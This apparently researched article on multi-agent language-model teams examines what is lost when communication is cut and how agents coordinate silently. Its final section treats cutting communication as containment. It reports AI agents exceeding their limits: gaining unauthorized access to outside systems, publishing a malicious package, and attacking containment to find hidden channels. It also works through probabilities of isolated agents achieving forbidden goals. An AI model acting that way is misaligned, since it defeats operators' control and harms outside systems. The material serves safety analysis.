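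On PlanCraft, independent agents scored 70.0% lower than a single agent. Many of its tasks are short sequences of steps. To make a diorite wall, for example, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. In one run, a coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Kim and colleagues suggest that messages used up resources the agents needed for reasoning, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the independent agents sent no messages and did worst. Their low score may have come from having fewer steps each, or from how the system combined their outputs.

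A PlanCraft team would still perform noticeably worse if its communication were cut, but an operator could more than make up for the loss by giving the whole task to one member.

Independent agents had the highest average on Terminal-Bench, but they beat the single agent by only one success in 180 attempts. Each model tried only 20 tasks per structure on this benchmark and on SWE-bench, so an individual model's score could easily be off by 20 points. The averages over nine models are more reliable.

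The independent agents also keep their link to the aggregator, which joins their outputs end to end without comparing them or taking a vote. Cutting that link too would leave three separate answers. But a better aggregator might raise the independent agents' scores, as the majority vote did in Choi and colleagues' study.

### Seventeen times the errors?

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produce while working, so they don't mean that independent agents get 17 times as many answers wrong.

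The difference in final answers is much smaller. Based on the study's overall success rates, independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks, single agents 53.4% and teams with a coordinator 53.7%, so independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as single agents. Coordinators probably catch some mistakes, but the 17.2 figure is a poor predictor of what happens when a team loses its coordinator.

The researchers fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's score from the model's ability, the number of tools, the structure and other factors. It explained 37% of the variation in scores among configurations held out of the fit, or 41% with a different measure of ability. It also correctly predicted the best structure in 87% of held-out cases. But when they applied it to web research with three newer models, it predicted every time that the hybrid would be best, and the hybrid never was.

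The newer models also differed in how well their agents worked separately. With GPT-5.2, independent agents scored 35%, compared with 45% for a single agent. With Gemini 3 Pro, independent agents scored 40%, slightly better than the single agent's 36%. The best teams whose agents could communicate scored 48% and 50% respectively, so cutting communication would have lowered the scores of both models.

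Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than it looks. It rests on a term in their equation that combines the single agent's score with the number of agents. If there were no real effect, a term that large would appear only 0.4% of the time under the standard analysis, but 10.5% of the time under one that accounts for the data coming from just six benchmarks.

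### One agent with the same thinking budget

Teams often generate more text than a single agent, which can improve their answers whether or not they communicate. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave teams and single agents the same limit on thinking tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

They expected single agents to do at least as well, for a reason that comes from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that team members write from C. Then

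I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. This is the *data processing inequality*. A summary of a contract may make its deadline easier to find, but can't reliably supply a deadline that the contract leaves out. An agent that has C could also write M itself and then answer as the receiver would have, so with ideal reasoning it can't do worse. Pynadath and Tambe's proof about sharing every observation uses much the same idea.

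Tran and Kiela tested four models on two sets of questions that require several linked facts. The table gives average accuracy for one agent and three of the five team designs. In the sequential design, each agent works on one step and passes its result to the next. In the design in the last column, agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

| Thinking limit (tokens) | One agent | Sequential team | Debating team | Separate agents and a judge |
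|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, the models had too little room for useful reasoning. At higher limits, the single agent had the highest average, though its lead over the debating team nearly disappeared at the largest limits. The agents did not always use all the tokens they were allowed. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on the harder questions, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent used about 260 and the sequential team about 530.

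The last two columns are the closest this study comes to a communication cut. At 1,000 tokens, debating agents scored 5.5 points higher than separate ones, but at 10,000 the two scored the same. A likely reason is that the separate agents split the thinking limit between them, and a small share isn't enough to work out an answer alone. So when every agent has the whole question and enough room to think, stopping the debate may cost nothing. (A judge still read all the answers, and the separate agents ran with more randomness than the debaters.)

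*At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) found a similar result with the total number of model calls held fixed. The team of agents scored 1.5 points higher than a single agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### When one agent can't use everything

The information-theoretic argument assumes that one agent has the whole context and uses it perfectly. Tran and Kiela damaged the context to test what happens when the agent can't do this. The single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team when they added irrelevant sentences or replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones. When they replaced 70%, the team was clearly better, perhaps because working in steps helped it filter out the random tokens.

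A long context can cause errors even when nothing is missing from it. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. Every transaction adds text to the agent's context, and the agent makes more errors as the context grows. A relay of agents avoids this because each agent starts with a short summary from the previous one, but every handover may lose something important.

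In their illustrative example, a single agent fails on about 1% of transactions at the start, 5% by the 22nd and 19% by the 100th. Each handover has a 2% chance of spoiling the result. Suppose a fresh agent takes over every five transactions. Multiplying the chances of success at every step gives these results:

| Transactions | One agent gets everything right | Relay gets everything right |
|---|---|---|
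| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

Anchan and Sen then measured both kinds of error for one small model on a real version of the task. From these measurements, they predicted that a relay would start to do better at about 10 transactions. They tested 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and the relay did better each time.

If a cut stops the summaries in a relay like this, the next agent doesn't know the running balance and can't continue correctly. So when a team's advantage comes from overcoming the limits of one agent's context, a cut can remove the whole advantage. But a single agent can sometimes get the same benefit by summarizing its own progress and clearing the rest of its context.

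*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in terms of message size. If messages could be any length, agents could pass on their full context, and the team could do whatever a single agent does. Shorter messages help when they leave out distractions but hurt when they leave out something the next agent needs.

### Data that no member has in full

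A single agent can't replace a team if no agent has all the information. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided data equally among 2 to 100 agents and asked every agent for an answer that depended on all of it. They ran 1,620 experiments with 30 tasks, three models and three channels: direct messages, broadcasts and shared files.

The tasks have three levels of difficulty. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others. In the middle tasks, such as computing running totals, agents mainly need results from their neighbors. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other. For comparison, the researchers gave all the data to one agent. The table gives the success rates for GPT-OSS-120B, first for the single agent and then for the team.

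| Agents sharing the data | Easiest tasks | Middle level | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% → 82.0% | 90.0% → 62.0% | 80.0% → 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% → 51.3% | 73.3% → 22.0% | 60.0% → 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% → 18.0% | 30.0% → 6.0% | 26.7% → 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% → 10.0% | 13.3% → 5.0% | 10.0% → 0% |

Even two-member teams lost 15% to 49% of the single agent's performance. The single agent also got worse as team size increased, because each member's share of the data stayed the same size, so the total grew with each added member.

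Liu and colleagues conclude that agents are good at exchanging data but bad at combining them, though the most common problem they found was a failure to collect the data. In 112 of about 300 runs they classified, agents submitted an answer too early. One had heard from only 28 of 100 agents. Other runs fit their conclusion better. In one, an agent had everything it needed and answered 619 instead of 620. In another, 100 agents gave 12 different answers to the same question.

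Communication probably still helps these agents. The experiment didn't test agents that couldn't communicate, but the likely result is easy to work out for some tasks. Suppose two agents each have half of a list and need its largest number. If they can't communicate, each can only report the largest number in its own half, so only one is right. With 100 agents, only one in 100 is right. If they need the sum of the list, none can calculate it. An agent might still guess the most common value correctly, since its share is a sample of the whole list.

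*PACE* does test agents that have divided information and can't communicate, though with a small, old model. Five agents had to choose one of four candidates. All of them saw the facts that favored a wrong candidate, and each also saw some of the facts that favored the right one. Agents that debated chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 7.7% for agents that voted without talking and 92.5% for a single agent with all the facts. Both groups scored below the 25% expected from guessing. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the agents' messages with messages about other questions, the score rose to 24.8%, so the debate's lead over the silent vote may have nothing to do with sharing facts.

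### Separate requests for the same code

The information an agent lacks can also be what another developer has requested. For *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues built 155 programming tasks in which two developers each give their own agent a request. Some pairs of requests are complementary. For example, one agent writes a lookup function and the other writes code that uses it, so they have to agree on what the function returns. Other pairs are contradictory because both agents need to change the same lines in conflicting ways, though a solution that satisfies both requests exists.

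A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded on 86% of complementary tasks and 62% of contradictory ones. Two agents, each with one request and unaware of the other, succeeded on 57% and 16%. Most of them completed their own request, but problems arose when the system merged their work. Giving agents a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss, because they read messages late or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. *CooperBench* had a similar result with older models: messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but didn't raise the final success rate.

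Cutting communication would therefore lower these pairs' current performance only a little. A pair that used its messages well would have much more to lose, since the single agent's scores show that most of the tasks are solvable.

### Which tasks depend on messages

The effect of cutting communication depends on what each agent already has and on whether somebody can still collect the results. The table lists the expected effects, including those for the joint work in ALEM and *AgentWorld*.

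| Feature of the task | Example | Expected effect of a cut | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent has the whole question and enough room to think | Exam questions | Little or no loss, and sometimes a gain, if something still combines the answers | Measured |
| Agents can research parts of a question separately | Financial analysis | Small loss if something still combines the results, and more if nothing does | Partly measured |
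| One agent can easily do the whole sequence | PlanCraft | Large loss for the team, but one member with the whole task does better than the team did | Measured with an aggregator |
| Agents have separate requests that affect the same code | Shared codebases | Little loss of individual work; joint work suffers if the agents had been using messages well | Partly measured |
| The task is too long for one context, so agents pass on summaries | Long ledgers | The relay fails, unless one agent can continue from its own notes | Inferred |
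| The answer depends on data held by other agents | Sums, sorting | Near-total loss, apart from lucky guesses | Inferred |
| Agents must act together or hand things over | ALEM, *AgentWorld* | Large loss of joint work, while individual work may continue | Measured |

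## How agents coordinate without messages

Agents that can't ask what their teammates are doing can sometimes work it out. They may share a rule that determines what each agent does, observe their teammates directly, find traces of their work, or predict what they have probably done. Most of these methods need preparation before communication is cut.

### Answers that stand out

People can share a rule without having agreed on it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York City if the two couldn't contact each other. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The respondents were from New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to the city arrive at Grand Central. Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*, meaning one that stands out to everyone,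 although other answers would work just as well if both people chose them.

Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. If both choose at random, they match once in 100 attempts on average. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that people often pick 1, 50 or 100. Two people who choose at random among those three match a third of the time.

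Aharon and colleagues gave language models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement with the *coordination index*, which is the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer:

coordination index = sum over all options of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

Here mⱼ is the number of players who chose option j, and n is the number of players. If ten players face four doors, and seven choose the leftmost while three choose the next, the index is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) ÷ (10 × 9), or 53%. Random choice would give 25%.

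The main comparison was between people and seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, people used several kinds of cue, some of them cultural, while the models tended to pick the central option. When told to pick the most culturally relevant option, the models matched or beat people on both sets.

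More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option on the list, which can't serve as a focal point when each player sees the list in a different order. All seven models are far weaker than the best current ones.

Focal points can therefore replace a message about which of several equally good options to take, if the agents have similar backgrounds and see the options described in the same way. They fail when different options stand out to different agents, and they can't convey private facts like the coin flips in the two-bit problem.

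### Copies of one model

Aharon and colleagues also found that models from the same family agree more often, because their answers vary less. For example, if a model picks the leftmost of four doors 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, two copies of it match with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 52%. If the model is instead paired with one that prefers the rightmost door just as strongly, they match only 16% of the time, less than the 25% expected if both chose at random.

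The same habit is harmful when agents need to make different choices. If the two agents must pick different doors, the copies succeed 48% of the time and the mixed pair 84%. Copies are also likely to misread a question in the same way, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

Agents running on the same model may not share the same habits. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one agent sees either a cat or a dog and its partner has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first agent can turn on a light without losing points, but the two have never agreed what the light means. It can also give up 5 points to remove a wall, so that its partner sees the animal. The pair averages zero if the partner has to guess what the light means, but is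 certain of a net 5 if the first agent removes the wall.

Each model treated an arbitrary choice as the obvious one. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for the cat, so it did well when paired with itself, but GPT-5.2, as its partner, reasoned that "on" naturally meant the dog.

Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so its partner learned nothing from the light. Knowing that its partner was a copy should have helped if GPT-5.2 had a stable idea of what the light meant. Small changes in wording also changed what the models did. Agents that wrote their strategies as programs often relied on alphabetical order, which a translation can reverse. Cat comes before dog in English, but *Katze* comes after *Hund* in German.

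When the agents shared an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, they consistently removed the wall in this game. In other games, the instruction made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option when they could have worked out a convention as they played. Newer models are not reliably better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than the older GPT-5.2.

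### Conventions that only training partners know

Agents that train together can develop much richer conventions, although agents that trained separately may not understand them. Researchers often study this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards of each color in order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can spend a hint to point out all of a partner's cards of one color or one number. Since hints are scarce, good players agree on extra meanings for them, such as "play the card I just pointed out".

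Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that such conventions can fail badly with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with a standard method scored 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 with agents from separate runs of that method. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

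Their remedy, *other-play*, makes arbitrary conventions useless during training. In Hanabi, swapping the colors changes nothing about the rules. Other-play therefore gives each agent its own random relabeling of the colors in every game, and trains the pair to maximize

average over all relabelings φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies and J is their expected score. With five colors there are 120 possible relabelings. A rule such as "red means discard" fails under most of them, while "this color hint means save the card" works under all of them.

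Other-play gives up some reward so that agents trained separately can coordinate, as a simpler game shows. Two agents each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1, but two such agents from separate runs match only one time in nine. Other-play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

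In Hanabi, other-play raised agents' score with partners they had not trained with from 2.52 to 15.32. Training agents to predict which cards were playable, without other-play, raised it to 17.65, and using both methods raised it to 22.07. Twenty people from a board game club averaged 15.75 points when playing with an other-play agent and 9.15 with an ordinary one.

Other-play removes only the conventions that depend on symmetries its designers have listed. One agent learned to use every color hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that survives other-play because it still works when the colors are swapped. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, other-play agents scored 23.98 with the partners they trained with but 17.36 with new ones. Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if the partner had acted at random, so no hidden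 meanings can develop. Agents trained with the basic form of this method scored 20.52 with their training partners and 20.41 with new ones.

Designers may not need to list symmetries. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, in an idealized form of training, rewarding agents enough for acting randomly makes every run end with the same policy. Other-play also seems to work when partners are trained with different implementations of it. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 11 versions of other-play whose agents could play the card game Yokai competently. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

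### Strangers who trained differently

All these methods assume that the strangers trained in the same way. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, dropped this assumption for Hanabi. They asked language models to write a playing program that would work with independently made partners. Each model had two hours to test and revise its program, but could test it only with other programs it had written itself. The finished program then played without the model's help.

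The partners included bots from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which learned from more than 100,000 games between people, and Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions popular with human players. Some models also received a written description of those conventions.

| Hanabi player | With itself | With others made the same way | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
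|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (IPPO) | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| The same with more randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same with written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network trained to imitate a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

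Extra randomness made separately trained agents almost perfectly compatible with each other but did little to improve their scores with other partners. Written conventions brought the scores of Fable's programs close to the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi gets with itself. The conventions didn't help with the bots trained on human games, so they seem to be useful mainly with partners who follow them. The best all-round player learned from a program that followed the conventions while also practicing with itself.

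The models did even better in Overcooked V2, a cooking game. In one layout, partners have to settle on a convention while they play. Agents that had trained together scored 145 with their partners and −81 with strangers, while Fable's programs scored 174 with partners and 172 with strangers. Programs written by different models also worked well together.

These results are much stronger than what Hayler and colleagues found with mostly older models, although the games differ and the newer models could revise their programs. Some of the success may come from what the models already knew. They probably weren't recalling the exact layouts, though, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six and still beat every earlier method on all of them.

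### Reading a partner's actions

An agent that can see its partner may not need a convention. Suppose a robot knows that its teammate is going to either the kitchen or the office, with equal probability. A robot bound for the kitchen turns left at each junction 90% of the time, and one bound for the office does so 20% of the time. After one left turn, the chance that the teammate is going to the kitchen is

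0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%

and after two it is 95%. The observer can then go to the office without a word from its teammate.

An agent can work out which of two aims a teammate has by watching it, if it has a clear view and a reasonably accurate idea of how the teammate behaves with each aim. This can replace messages about intentions, but it takes time, and it fails when both aims call for the same first moves. The programs that Chirra and colleagues examined similarly tracked a partner's behavior, detected when it departed from an established convention, and changed their own behavior to form a new one.

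Two agents that watch each other can also get stuck. Hayler and colleagues include a game in which agents meet in a narrow tunnel and have to break a tie, a problem Waymo's self-driving cars have had. If both agents follow the same deterministic rule, both may back up and then both drive forward again. If each drives forward with probability 1/2, there is a 1/2 chance each turn that exactly one does, so the tie lasts two turns on average.

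### Traces in the surroundings

An ant that finds food lays a scent trail on its way back to the nest. Other ants follow the trail and add to it, so the colony concentrates on food that many ants have reached. When the food runs out, the ants stop renewing the trail and it fades. Biologists call this *stigmergy*, meaning coordination in which agents respond to changes others have made to their surroundings.

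Such a trace is a channel, because it carries information from one agent to another. The ants don't need to meet, as long as they share the same ground. AI agents use traces too. The copies of Claude in Carlini's compiler project claimed tasks with text files, and a half-mined rock in ALEM shows how long a teammate has left to finish it. This channel stays open if a cut leaves the shared folder or the rock in place.

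Traces can replace messages about work that is finished, under way or still to do, provided that agents interpret them the same way and each trace lasts about as long as it is true. A scent trail that fades too fast won't lead others to the food. A text file doesn't fade, so if an agent claims a task in one and then crashes, the others may leave that task alone indefinitely unless the claim expires.

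Agents can coordinate to some extent with very limited shared feedback. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of language models guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, see each other's guesses or know the group's size. After each round, they learned only whether their total was too high or too low.

Identical agents overcorrect together. Suppose ten agents are trying to choose numbers that add up to 437, and they always choose the same number as each other. Their total is always a multiple of ten, so once they are close they alternate between 430 and 440. They can reach 437 if seven of them choose 44 and three choose 43, but no agent can tell which group it belongs to.

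Groups running on GPT-4.1 could often solve the task anyway, partly because their answers varied. Raising the randomness setting from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about half. Each additional member lowered the odds by about 8%, so the odds for a group of 15 were a little over a third of those for a group of three.

Riedl then ran 600 groups of ten agents. Some agents received only the rules, some also received a personality, and some received a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Agents with that instruction more often settled into stable, different roles, and their combined behavior became more predictable. But the groups' success rates didn't differ significantly.

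The evidence for "emergent coordination" is statistical. One test measures whether the group's total error predicts its own future values better than the individual guesses do. Only about 3.5% of groups passed at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, although the pooled results were highly significant. So the experiment shows that prompts can change how silent agents divide a task, but gives little evidence that this helps them finish it.

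### Predicting what a lost message contained

An agent that can neither see its teammates nor find their traces can still estimate what they are doing. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, from November 2026, describes Herald, a small neural network that does this for trained teams. Normally, each agent in these teams broadcasts its last action and a compact summary of its situation at every step. Herald runs on the receiving agent and fills in what doesn't arrive:

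1. It records which messages arrived and how many steps have passed since it last heard from each teammate.
2. It updates a fixed-size memory of how the team's situation has been changing.
3. For each missing message, it uses this memory, and any messages that did arrive, to estimate the probability of each possible content.
4. It gives each estimate a confidence between 0 and 1, and the agent reduces the estimate's influence accordingly. At a confidence of 0.5, an estimate gets half the weight it would have had as a real message, before the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

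The designers first trained Herald on recordings of the team with perfect communication, from which they deleted messages at random. Because teammates behave differently when they act on estimates than when they receive every message, the designers then trained Herald on games played with it switched on. Skipping this second round lowered the win rate in one battle by 5 percentage points. The team's own policies stayed the same throughout.

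The table gives win rates in five StarCraft II battles. The four middle columns show different ways to handle a 90% loss of messages.

| Battle | All messages arrive | Herald | Reuse the last message | Ignore missing messages | Team's own model fills the gaps | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m (8 agents) | 81.8% | 79.2% | 76.3% | 74.3% | 36.8% | 51.6% |
| 2s3z (5 agents) | 80.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
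| 3s_vs_3z (3 agents) | 93.0% | 91.6% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 51.6% | 70.9% |
| 5m_vs_6m (5 agents) | 39.3% | 30.1% | 0.5% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Corridor (6 agents) | 57.9% | 52.5% | 16.5% | 13.5% | 8.1% | 6.1% |

On average, Herald kept 92.1% of the win rate achieved with perfect communication. But poor predictions can be worse than none. The teams already had an internal model that could predict missing messages, but in four of the five battles they did better with no messages than with its predictions.

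Losing 90% of messages is also much less severe than a complete cut. In Corridor, each agent listens to five teammates, so the chance that at least one message gets through at a given step is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Herald uses each message that arrives to correct its estimates. The tests went up to 97.5% loss, where an agent still receives a message about once every eight steps, but they did not include a complete cut.

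Teams that can prepare to work without messages may do better without prediction. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, a team that never had messages won 77% of its Corridor battles, more than Herald's team won even with perfect communication. But the team without messages trained for eight times as many steps, so the comparison is rough.

### How shared knowledge decays

Predictions get worse during a long silence because each one builds on the last. Suppose a robot predicts its teammate's position once per second, and every prediction adds 0.1 meters of new error. If a fraction a of the old error carries over, then

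new error = a × old error + 0.1

The outcome depends on *a*. If the teammate follows a fixed patrol route, small deviations shrink and *a* is below 1. If it drifts freely, old errors persist and *a* equals 1. In a fight, a small difference in position can change whom the teammate attacks and where it goes next, so errors grow and *a* is above 1.

| Seconds since the last message | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
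|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| 10 | 0.7 m | 1.0 m | 1.6 m |
| 20 | 0.9 m | 2.0 m | 5.7 m |
| 40 | 1.0 m | 4.0 m | 44.3 m |

With one message per second, the average run of lost messages from a given teammate lasts 10 seconds at 90% loss and 40 seconds at 97.5%. Predictions stay fairly good for 10 seconds in all three cases. After a complete cut, the prediction error keeps growing except in the patrol case, where it levels off at 1 meter.

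Facts that agents shared before the cut also go out of date. Suppose each fact, such as which stairwell is open, has a 2% chance of changing every minute. After ten minutes, each fact is still true with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. If a plan depends on ten such facts, the chance that all of them still hold is only 13%. This may partly explain why written plans did little to help the silent teams in *AgentWorld*.

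A convention such as "take the leftmost door" doesn't go out of date in this way, because it contains no information about where any agent is or what has happened. It stops working only if the task changes, for example if the leftmost door is locked and only one of the agents can see the lock.

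## Cutting communication as a means of containment

Most of the experiments so far tested how well a team could cope without communication. An operator might also cut communication to stop a group of agents from doing harm. This is a form of *containment*, which means limiting how agents can affect the outside world, whatever they are trying to do. In this case the operator wants the group to perform badly, so anything that helps it keep working without messages makes containment harder.

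### The case for a cut

Cutting communication can stop agents from acting together, as the silent teams' low scores for joint work in ALEM suggest. It should also disrupt harmful plans that need several agents to respond to each other. A plan that only needs them to act at the same time might still work, because the agents can agree on a time before the cut.

A cut also stops agents from pooling what they discover. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another came into contact. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the group reached milestones its members would probably not have reached alone. Companies also pool agents' work deliberately. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, according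 to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures.

The third benefit of cutting communication is that errors and hostile instructions have fewer ways to spread from one agent to the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that quirks that are harmless in one agent might compound into harmful results across a group.

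### The case against

Cutting communication between agents leaves each one with its own abilities, tools and aims. In an assessment of its models' behavior, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In every run, one agent worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

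Cutting communication between the agents would have made no difference to these incidents, because the agents had no contact with each other. Anthropic believes that isolating the exercises from the internet, as it had intended, would have prevented all four.

Agents that can't communicate also can't check each other's work. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a faulty agent reduced its team's performance much less when another agent compared or reviewed the answers. An agent's teammates may be the first to notice that it has gone wrong, and an operator who cuts communication because they suspect a fault stops those teammates from warning each other.

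Finally, a cut has to cover every channel. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, reports that when the company's strongest models attacked its containment in tests, the weaknesses they found included a way to communicate across isolated tasks. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has concluded that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models, and it now monitors them in almost all uses as well.

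Both sides can be right, because some harms need many agents and others need only one. Two simple calculations show how much this matters.

### Illustration 1: one success is enough

Suppose 1,000 isolated agents each attempt something forbidden, and each has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.004%

so at least one agent succeeds 99.996% of the time. On average, ten do. The agents never communicate in this example, so there is nothing for a cut to remove. To bring the chance of any success below 5%, the operator would have to run no more than five agents, or reduce each agent's chance to about one in 19,500.

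Even a very low incident rate can cause trouble. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three of the four incidents. Those three involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 1,000 independent runs would have about a 4% chance of including an incident, but 141,000 would almost certainly include one.

*你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's multi-agent experiments, describes another experiment in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum where they could review each other's findings. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents that searched separately found 21.

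That comparison is unfair because the group generated about four times as much text and searched more code. About half of its findings came from parts of the projects that the separate agents had no instructions to search. In the parts that both searched, the group and the separate agents generated about the same amount of text for each flaw they found. Only 12 findings were common to both, so communication may have changed which flaws the agents found more than how efficiently they found them.

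### Illustration 2: five discoveries

Now suppose a harmful project needs five separate discoveries, and each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of making each one. If the agents pool their results, the group lacks a given discovery only when all 100 agents miss it. The chance that it has all five is

(1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰)⁵ = 99.99%

An isolated agent has to make all five by itself, which happens with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The chance that at least one of the 100 agents does so is about 0.1%. In this example, cutting all communication makes success about a thousand times less likely.

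An incomplete cut can be much less effective. The table shows what happens if the same 100 agents can communicate only within isolated groups.

| Agents per group | Groups | Chance that some group has all five discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99.99% |
| 50 | 2 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 5 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 71% |
| 5 | 20 | 21% |
| 2 | 50 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.1% |

Splitting the agents into five groups barely helps contain them. If the operator isolates all 100 agents and ten of them still find a channel the operator missed, those ten have a 12% chance of collecting all five discoveries, more than 100 times the chance for all 100 agents in full isolation.

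The benefit of cutting communication also shrinks when there are more agents or they have more time to search. With 10,000 isolated agents instead of 100, the chance that one of them makes all five discoveries rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Time has an even larger effect. If each agent can keep what it finds and has ten times as long to search, its chance of making each discovery rises from 10% to 65%, and at least one of the 100 almost certainly makes all five. So against agents that can keep searching, a cut may only delay the discoveries, which helps if the operator uses that time to respond.

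The example assumes that no discovery makes the next one easier, though in practice an agent with four of the five discoveries might find the last one quickly. It also assumes that a group that can communicate will share everything it finds and combine it, which many of the language-model teams failed to do.

### Agents with the same blind spots

Both illustrations assume independent attempts, but many groups consist of copies of one model. 冷眸 reports that agents built on the same model varied little in Anthropic's experiments and often made the same choice at important points. Four of the six runs in the incidents that Anthropic's scan found were repeats of one exercise, in which the same model attacked the same target each time.

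If the 1,000 agents in the first illustration are perfect copies that always do the same thing, they either all succeed or all fail, so the chance that any of them succeeds is only 1%.

In a less extreme and more realistic case, only one target in ten has a weakness that these agents can find, and each agent has a 10% chance of finding it. Each agent's overall chance of success is still 1%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now about 10%. For the second illustration, suppose the agents can make only half of all discoveries, and each agent has a 20% chance of making any given one of those.

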